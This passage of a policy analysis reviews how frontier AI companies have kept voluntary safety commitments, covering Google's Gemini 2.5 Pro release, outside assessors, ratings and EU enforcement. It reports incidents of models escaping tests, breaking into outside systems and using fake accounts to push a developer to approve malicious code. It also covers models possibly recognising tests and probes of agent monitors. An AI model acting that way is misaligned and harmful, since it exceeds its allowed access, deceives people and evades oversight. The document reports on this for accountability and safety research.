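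| Meta | "Uniquely" enables a scenario that could lead to catastrophe | Stops development if it can't reduce the risk; withholds less dangerous models that still give significant help |
| Amazon | Lets a non-expert reliably make and use a weapon, beyond what other public tools allow | Withholds the model until safeguards are adequate |
| xAI | Answers at least one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | Withholds the model |

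The comparisons built into these thresholds could matter more than the adjectives. Suppose a free model already online can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a company trains a new model that can do the same. Under OpenAI's wording, the new model crosses the threshold because nothing available in 2021 gave that help. Under Amazon's, it arguably doesn't, because it adds nothing to what other public tools allow. Meta could argue that such a model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything. If a company measures its models against its competitors', its threshold loosens whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model.

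xAI's threshold is the easiest to check, but it measures how often the model refuses and not what it knows. Its threshold for dishonesty is generous as well: xAI will deploy a model that lies in just under half of the cases in a standard test. The Seoul text permits thresholds based on safeguards, so this is a poor choice more than a breach.

METR's counts are fairly generous. As evidence of Google's halting conditions, METR cites a passage on when Google may go ahead. Naver's framework says only that "in theory, there may be cases" in which it should not deploy a system. A stricter reader would count fewer than nine companies with a real condition for halting deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the same number of frameworks that month, put the median score at about 18% and found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept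 its commitments. Some of the wording has since changed. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its policy during 2026.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a safety report. Within days it had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME. On 2 April the company told Fortune that it had tested the model internally before release and that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told a journalist that the card was missing because the release was experimental, and that Google would publish one when the model went into production.

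Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It has seven numbered pages and a cover. Its safety scores are percentage changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on measures such as how often the model broke content rules. It contains no results on weapons or hacking and doesn't mention outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, called the documentation "meager".

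Google published a much fuller version of the model card on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release. The version updated on 9 May, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), has 17 numbered pages. Google found that the model did not reach any of the danger levels in its framework. But the model did cross an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, so Google planned to test more often and speed up work on its safeguards. The card mentions "third party external testers" but does not name them.

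On 29 August, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust". PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. The letter now has 63 signatories, from the devolved legislatures as well as Westminster. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, both date the Seoul summit to February 2024, but the companies made the commitments there on 21 May.

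Google then told TIME that it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The institute received the model only after its public release.

### The case for each side

The parliamentarians argued that a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the developer calls it. People need safety information when deciding whether to rely on a model, and governments need it while they can still respond. Google had helped establish these standards, then released arguably the most capable model in the world without any public evidence that it was safe. Google would not tell journalists whether government testers had examined the model. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked for a plain definition of deployment, a timetable for future safety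 reports, and the names of outside testers with the dates of their work.

Google had a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. It said it had tested the model before release and was fulfilling its commitments. The Seoul text doesn't require a report on release day, doesn't define deployment, and leaves the use of outside evaluations to the company. It also didn't require Google to give the British institute anything, because Google's home government is the United States. Google's eventual report was long and specific, and included unflattering results. Some observers who followed the dispute thought other companies were much worse at publishing safety results, and that a strict deadline would make safety staff rush their tests.

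### Was the model deployed in March?

The experimental label is the weakest part of Google's defence. The Seoul text doesn't define "deploy", but the duty to assess risks before deployment exists because outsiders can misuse a model once they have access to it, whether or not it is labelled experimental. A small trial with selected users might not count as deployment, but a free release to the public plainly does.

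Google's own documents also undermine the label. The April card describes a "preview" model, but its results come from the version released in March under a different label, and a note in the May card confirms that both names referred to the same model.

Other companies use similar labels. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 as a "research preview," so a reading of the commitments that exempted such releases would have exempted the most influential AI product so far.

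### Did Google assess the risks first?

Google says it ran internal tests before releasing the model, and nobody has shown otherwise. That probably satisfies the wording of the first paragraph of the Seoul commitments, which doesn't specify what tests a company must run. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only that Google breached the paragraph's spirit, partly because the first report came so late, though a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late.

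A better question is whether Google could rely on tests of an earlier model. In the May card, Google said that tests on Gemini 2.0 had "given us confidence" that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a danger level. This reasoning depends on a safety margin. Google sets its early-warning lines well below the danger levels, and if one model stays under a line, Google assumes that models built before the next round of tests won't reach the danger level above it. The assumption held for 2.5, which stayed below every danger level, but the model crossed the warning line for cyberattacks, so the margin was smaller than before.

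It is unclear whether Google knew that on 25 March. The April card lists tests under its safety framework among the activities "held prior to release". The May card drops that phrase and describes the framework tests separately. The change could be ordinary editing, and "release" in the April card might have meant the preview rather than the experimental version. Google could settle this by publishing the dates of its tests. Until it does, the charge that it failed to assess the risks isn't proved. Still, an assessment that relied on an older model for the worst dangers would serve the clause's purpose poorly.

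### Did it need outside testers before release?

Under the first paragraph, companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The opening list commits them to "internal and external red-teaming" without that qualifier, but sets no time for it. Google did eventually use outsiders, so on the wording alone, giving the British institute access after release was not a breach.

The pledge's purpose favours earlier access, because a tester who finds a serious problem after release can no longer prevent it. Google's past conduct also favours earlier access. It had given the institute earlier generations of Gemini, and in 2024 it was reportedly the only leading developer to have done so before release. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, OpenAI gave the same institute extensive access to GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. That was too late to show what was normal in March,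 but it shows that early access was practical.

Critics can fairly say that Google did less than before and less than it could have, but they can't show that it broke this promise. Google has also not said when Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis did their work, so some outside testing may have happened before the release.

### Was the report too late?

Neither reporting clause sets a deadline, and some observers concluded that Google might not have broken any commitment by publishing late. But on a literal reading, nobody could ever break a promise to report that has no time limit. When a contract doesn't specify timing, courts usually require performance within a reasonable time, and that seems a sensible way to read a pledge.

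What is reasonable depends on the report's purpose. The report mostly serves people using the model, so each week that millions use it without a report defeats some of that purpose. Google's past conduct gives mixed guidance. It was among the first to propose model cards, in 2019, but by early April 2025 it had not published one for another recent model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025).

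Other signatories were inconsistent too. OpenAI published a report on the day it released o3 and o4-mini, but took 22 days for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took for its first card. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. These lapses don't excuse Google, because OpenAI's same-day report shows that a developer can publish on time if it plans to.

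Google's two defences are also hard to reconcile. If it had finished its safety tests before 25 March, it had little reason to hold back the important results for 34 days. If it needed those weeks to finish testing, the delay is easier to excuse, but its assessment before release was less complete than it implied. Bankston suggested at the time that either the testing was unfinished or Google had a new policy of withholding results until a full release.

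A few weeks' delay could be reasonable for a detailed report, particularly if the company publishes a short summary of the dangerous capabilities on release day. Google published no such summary. The promise set no deadline, so Google did not miss one, but there is a fairly strong case that it reported later than the promise reasonably allowed.

### Did Google explain who had tested the model?

The parliamentarians' strongest charge concerns the eighth paragraph, which requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. This requirement is not qualified by "as appropriate", and the exception for commercial secrets is in the seventh paragraph.

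The April card did not mention outside testers. Later versions did, but they did not make clear whether any government had been involved, although governments are the first outsiders the paragraph lists. Google also declined to answer when Fortune asked directly. According to PauseAI, further technical reports up to June did not name the testers either. Google identified some of them on 29 August, 157 days after release.

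Google's best reply is that the paragraph requires a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list of names for every model. The wording allows that reading and sets no deadline, and Google did eventually answer. But even a general account is poor if it omits whether governments take part. The delay is also harder to excuse than the delay in the main report, because nobody had to finish an experiment first. Google only had to write one sentence, and it passed up several opportunities to do so. The clause would have required the same of Google even if other companies had stayed silent.

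This charge holds for April to August, when, on any natural reading of the clause, Google wasn't doing what it had promised. PauseAI's phrase "explicitly violated" is a little strong, because the clause has no date.

### The earlier dispute over access for UK testers

Google's critics could at least argue from an agreed text. There was hardly any text to argue from in an earlier dispute over whether companies had promised to let the British government test their models before release.

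In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). Because of the "or", a company could keep this pledge by giving priority access to a model already on sale. At the Bletchley summit that November, Sunak went further, announcing that governments and companies had agreed to test new models before release. *Top tech firms to let governments vet AI tools*, a newspaper report reposted by RNA News, reports that companies including Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had agreed to this.

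By the following spring, the promise seemed to have failed. The Center for AI Safety, summarising Politico's reporting, wrote that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the British institute before deployment, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

UK AISI gave a more positive account in May 2024. It referred to a "testing agreement at Bletchley", reported that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, and described "real engagement" from the leading companies. It did not name the model or the companies. One test is consistent with Politico's account, and UK AISI needed the companies' cooperation, which gave it a reason not to complain about them in public.

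No detailed agreement signed by the companies appears to be public, so it is hard to say whether anybody broke a promise. The Bletchley Declaration doesn't establish what the companies promised, because its signatories were governments. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government* conflates the declaration with the companies' agreement to voluntary testing by describing one as the result of the other.

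The pledge's purpose is clearer than its terms. According to Pinsent Masons, the government expected the institute's tests to inform decisions and act as an early warning, but the institute would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for releases. A warning about a new model is most useful before its release. But because the institute doesn't decide on releases, it could still do useful work after them, so the purpose alone can't establish a duty to hand over every model in advance.

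The companies' silence is some evidence against them. A prime minister had said publicly what they had agreed to, and a company that thought he was wrong had good reason to correct him, but also good reason not to embarrass the head of a government it hoped to influence. The companies can probably be held to a promise to cooperate on testing before release, which is enough to criticise a developer that made no effort to do so. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that each had promised access to every new model.

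### What the disputes changed

The next agreements were clearer about timing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. American officials may have learned from the British experience, or they may have preferred written terms anyway. Testing before release also became more common in Britain, as OpenAI's work with the British institute shows, though the companies' own interest in finding flaws probably contributed as much as Politico's story did.

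Google published both the April card and the fuller version after the first round of criticism, but it had already promised a card, so the pressure may have affected only the timing. There is stronger evidence that the August 2025 letter changed something, because Google named its testers in response to questions about the letter. When Google announced Gemini 3 that November, it volunteered that the British institute had received early access and that Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis had assessed the model.

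Google does not appear to have adopted the letter's definition of deployment or committed to a timetable for future reports. The Seoul text still has no deadline for reports, although a California law now requires large developers to publish one by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

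## Reporting, shared tests and outside assessors

Much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro concerned facts that Google had and its critics lacked, such as when Google ran its tests and who took part. Four tools can bring such facts out earlier. Companies can fill in a common questionnaire, government institutes can run the same tests, outside groups can grade companies in public, and assessors can work inside a company. A questionnaire is best at exposing disagreements over what a term means. Shared tests and ratings mostly help with disagreements over proof. Assessors can also help with disagreements over thresholds, because they see evidence that a company won't publish.

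### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct had no monitoring system when it appeared in October 2023. The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor companies' voluntary use of it, according to the G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries and opened it to others on 7 February 2025. Its seven parts follow the code's subjects, from identifying risks to marking AI-generated content. One of the opening questions is how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, so respondents state an interpretation that researchers otherwise have to infer.

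According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their answers are accurate and renew them every year. The OECD publishes the answers without vouching for them. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that being listed is neither an endorsement nor a certification.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists the first 13 companies to commit to taking part. Seven were Japanese, unsurprisingly, since Japan began the process. Five had signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and xAI were not on the list.

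Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 submissions for the OECD. The organisations that submitted them included educational institutions as well as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, and the larger technology companies tended to go further in assessing risks to society as a whole. The smaller organisations may have read the code as covering only faults in their own products, or they may have had fewer societal risks to assess, as a telecoms company that builds on someone else's model does. The submissions alone don't show which explanation is right.

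The form also can't reveal differences that its questions don't cover. Two companies may both answer that they "red-team" their models, even though one hires outsiders for a month and the other gives its own staff an afternoon. A follow-up question about who did the testing, and for how long, would reveal the difference. The OECD can request further submissions between the yearly reports, and it could use them to ask such questions.

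In May 2026 the OECD simplified the form to make it easier for small and medium-sized companies to complete, and aligned it with several other risk management systems (OECD (2026)). It asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next analysis. The change should bring in more organisations, but most small companies don't train frontier models, so their answers will do little to narrow the disputes over the Seoul commitments. A simpler form may also collect less detail about how companies interpret their commitments. If the questions have changed, it will also be harder to tell whether a company's answers differ from last year's because its practice changed.

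### One model, several testers

When governments test AI models themselves, two institutes can get different results from the same model. The group working on this problem was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK technology ministry (DSIT) announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", which fits the group's narrower focus on measurement methods.

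Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint exercises. In the first, in 2024, they tested one of Meta's Llama models on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. According to the network, they documented their methods so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The teams covered ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's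 safeguards, and gave them to two models with public weights. Both a language model and people graded the answers.

Safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. The AI grader and the human graders disagreed on some answers, and the AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. The teams concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture, better-tested instructions for the AI grader and clearer guidelines for the human graders.

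The disagreement between graders is the more useful result for comparing interpretations. Suppose a model first refuses and then gives half of the forbidden answer. A grader who looks for a refusal will mark the response safe, but one who looks for harmful content will not. Two governments could therefore report different failure rates for the same transcripts, and each might suspect the other of being lax or alarmist, when they only need to agree on a rule for mixed answers.

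The network's third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists the problem areas as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Testers of agents must also decide how many attempts to allow. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, a team that allows one attempt per task will report a success rate of about 30%. A team that allows five, and counts a task as solved if any attempt works, will report about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), assuming that the attempts are independent. If the danger threshold is 50%, the two teams will disagree about whether the model has crossed it, although neither has made a mistake. The one-attempt rate measures how reliable the agent is, while the five-attempt rate is closer to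 what a persistent attacker could achieve with it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has started to write such choices down. Its July 2026 guide to automated testing, *Best Practice* (2026), begins with how to define an evaluation's purpose and select tests. Governments that follow the same guide should have fewer arguments about what counts as proof, but they can still disagree about whether 50% is the right threshold.

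Uneven participation is another weakness. The United States hosted the network's first meeting but is not on the lists of participants in the second and third exercises. The government of the country where most leading developers are based therefore had little part in working out the shared methods.

### What the public ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, publishes the best-known rating of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford and other universities, are narrower.

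| Rating | What the raters look at | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and governance | Seven experts grade each area and weigh the indicators as they see fit |
| Evaluation of safety frameworks | 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries | A percentage for each framework |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 facts that a company could disclose about its models | One point for each fact |

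OpenAI's ratings show how much the criteria matter. The index gave its safety framework a C+, one of the better grades, but the evaluation of frameworks gave no company more than 35%. OpenAI may have improved its framework in the six months between the two ratings, but the larger reason for the difference is probably that the index's experts judged each framework by their own sense of what is good, while the other team counted the elements of risk management it contained.

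Ratings of OpenAI's openness also differ. The index gave the company a B- for sharing information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it zero on how it acquires training data, because its documentation for o3 and o4-mini named the sources (public information, partners, users and trainers) but did not describe the methods, which the criterion covers. The two scores are compatible, since the index's grade covers ten indicators. But OpenAI could cite the B- and a critic could cite the zero, both from respectable sources. Someone judging a particular pledge should use the criterion closest to its wording rather than the overall grade.

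Another drawback for this purpose is that the index publishes the average of the experts' grades and keeps the individual grades confidential. A company that every expert considers mediocre can get the same C as one that half of them rate highly and half rate poorly. In the second case, it would be useful to know that the experts evidently disagree about what good practice requires.

Ratings are more reliable when the promise is simple, such as the Seoul promise to publish a framework. The index found that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework in June 2026.

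### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", similar to the access some bank supervisors have inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The White House plan that both companies signed later that month was weaker on this point. As Anthropic describes it, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge did not mention employee-like access.

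Anthropic gave that access to six people from METR in October (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

| Assessor | What it examines | Who controls the scope | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | METR's staff have employee-like access | Its own assessments; Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
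| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI provides selected models and records for four agreed questions | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access | Its findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
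| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Agreed with OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience | Findings as the work progresses |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, which supports his argument. OpenAI presents the programme as carrying out the White House plan. Both can be right, because Altman's pledge requires employee-like access and the plan doesn't. OpenAI could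 settle the disagreement by stating whether it still intends to keep the pledge. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so the current terms may be a first stage.

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Conversations with staff are often the quickest way to learn how a company understands its own commitments, so this rule gives OpenAI some control over whether that understanding becomes public. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce can report which access requests OpenAI declined, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

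Anthropic's arrangement gives METR more freedom, but it has critics too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No". METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects to the comparison with banks, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank supervisor's powers come from law. These are good reasons not to call METR a regulator, but weaker reasons to ignore its findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic.

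### Low risk, for different reasons

One of those findings came in October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) built the case on eight main claims. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm misalignment could cause.

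In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough. They placed much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

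METR's review was fairly light. METR did the review before it had embedded access and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

Anyone who compared only the conclusions would record agreement, but the difference would appear with a more capable model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough to cause it, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards.

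| | Capable enough | Misaligned, if capable | Gets past safeguards, if both | Risk | Risk once a model is certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist about alignment | 20% | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Optimist about capability | 1% | 40% | 50% | 0.2% | 20% |

Two people can agree that a risk is one in 500, then disagree after a jump in capability, with one putting it at one in 100 and the other at one in five, even though they have changed their minds only about what the model can do. It would therefore help if a company and its assessor each stated what evidence would make them abandon a conclusion they share. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) makes a similar suggestion, that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims.

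In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from models that speed up AI research. But the two differed over Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how close the call was. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. In the private version of its report, it put its central estimate just under two and conceded the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

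METR couldn't have found this without access to the private version. But readers have to take much on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to describe the redacted evidence in general terms, and warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all would not necessarily have produced agreement.

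A dispute over a British test supports that warning. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations in nine of UK AISI's 43 test runs. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about why newer models did better. Their training may have improved, or they may have realised they were being tested. More runs of the same test won't show which explanation is right, but a test the models can't recognise might.

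### Whether companies changed what they did

The visible effects of these tools are mostly on disclosure. There is also some evidence that they have changed conduct, and the clearest case was almost accidental.

In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and notified everyone affected, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Preparing records for an outsider exposed the gap before METR had examined anything, although Anthropic might have found it later anyway.

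After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI stopped leaving internet access on as standard practice in its cyber tests.

METR has also tried to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their AI agents. Its staff found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in three weeks. They found others at OpenAI, working with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR separately describes how OpenAI followed up its recommendations on experiments with gpt-oss, a model with public weights. This account is better evidence than a company's general assurance that outside testing is useful, because a reader can compare each recommendation with OpenAI's response.

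There is little evidence that ratings influence what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the latest AI Safety Index after it published a more detailed framework, but this was an improvement in disclosure. The institute also noticed that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law probably prompted the updates more than a wish for better grades did. Over the same period, four leading companies weakened their promises to pause, despite knowing that the institute would mark them down.

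### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer, and researchers have measured the results. In 1984 a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of good practice that its members had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations impose such codes mostly in industries that the public considers dangerous or doesn't trust, a description that fits frontier AI quite well.

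In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the code worked in its first years. They compared about 1,500 companies using the toxic emissions figures that American plants must report to the government, adjusting for each plant's size and products. Members cut their pollution more slowly than other companies. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the code's reputation without doing the work. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox pointed out that the programme cost members little and had no way to enforce its rules.

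Later research complicates this. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants. In a separate article that year, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. A likely explanation is that accidents damage the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If AI pledges follow the same pattern, companies will take more care to prevent theft of their models than to prevent dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, so assessors should spend more of their time on those dangers.

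The comparison has limits. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to look better than they are. The White House pledges seem to have drawn better performers first, since the earliest signatories scored highest in the study by Wang and colleagues. Responsible Care also now requires outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*, so the early results don't show how the audited version performs.

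American nuclear operators built a stricter system after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sends teams of experienced engineers into each plant every couple of years and reports the results confidentially to the company's leadership. A bad result can raise a plant's insurance costs, and the government regulator can close a plant. Without these penalties, the secrecy would make the system a poor model. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sharply criticised the owner's management, and the company's two top executives left within months.

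## Giving a body the authority to decide

Confidential reviews of American nuclear plants mattered partly because a government regulator could close a plant. Nobody has comparable power under the Seoul commitments or the Paris Call. But European Union and California laws now impose similar duties on some of the same companies, and each gives someone the power to enforce them. Other bodies can also interpret what companies should do, but with less authority or less openly.

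| Body | Who can bring a dispute | Does its reading bind? | How fast? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | The Commission; companies that build on a model can complain, and a scientific panel can raise an alert | Its decisions bind the company unless EU courts overturn them; its guidelines don't | No known decision in its first four months with full powers | Guidelines are; companies' replies generally aren't |
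| EU courts | A company challenging a decision, or a national court with a question | Yes | Usually years | Yes |
| California courts, under SB 53 | Only the state's attorney general | Yes | No known case yet | Yes |
| US federal testing framework | The government and the developer deal with each other directly | Voluntary on paper | Within weeks | No |
| OECD National Contact Points | Almost anyone with an interest in the matter | No | A year or more | Final statements are |

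The International Court of Justice took 30 months to answer one question about the right to strike, and companies can't bring cases there. The conference under the Council of Europe's convention on AI will only be able to recommend interpretations.

### The EU's act, code and guidelines

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are spread across three documents. The AI Act sets out the duties, which began to apply to new models in August 2025. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from companies and others, describes how a developer can meet them. The Commission's guidelines explain whom the duties cover, including when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it.

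For incident reports, the code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. A signatory and the AI Office can still disagree about whether a breach was serious, but they have much less reason to argue about whether a report was late.

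Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow the code. The Commission also takes their commitments into account when it sets fines. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way and can expect more questions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

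Following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The Act gives a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow official European standards. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts either, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Signatories can raise questions in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and the Office publishes answers to common ones. This is quicker than a lawsuit and lets companies hear each other's problems. But a company that gets an informal answer in private learns only what officials currently think, and its competitors may have heard something different. The Office could help by publishing any answer that settles what a commitment means, with the company's name removed.

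The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act gives the right to complain to the Commission only to companies that build AI systems on the model in question. A company attacked by someone else's model doesn't qualify unless it also builds on that model, though it can still write to the AI Office, which may not respond.

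### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

The first dispute over these powers concerns an attack of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had reached outside organisations during tests. The AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found their disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

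On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings, although some coverage had called the October requests an investigation.

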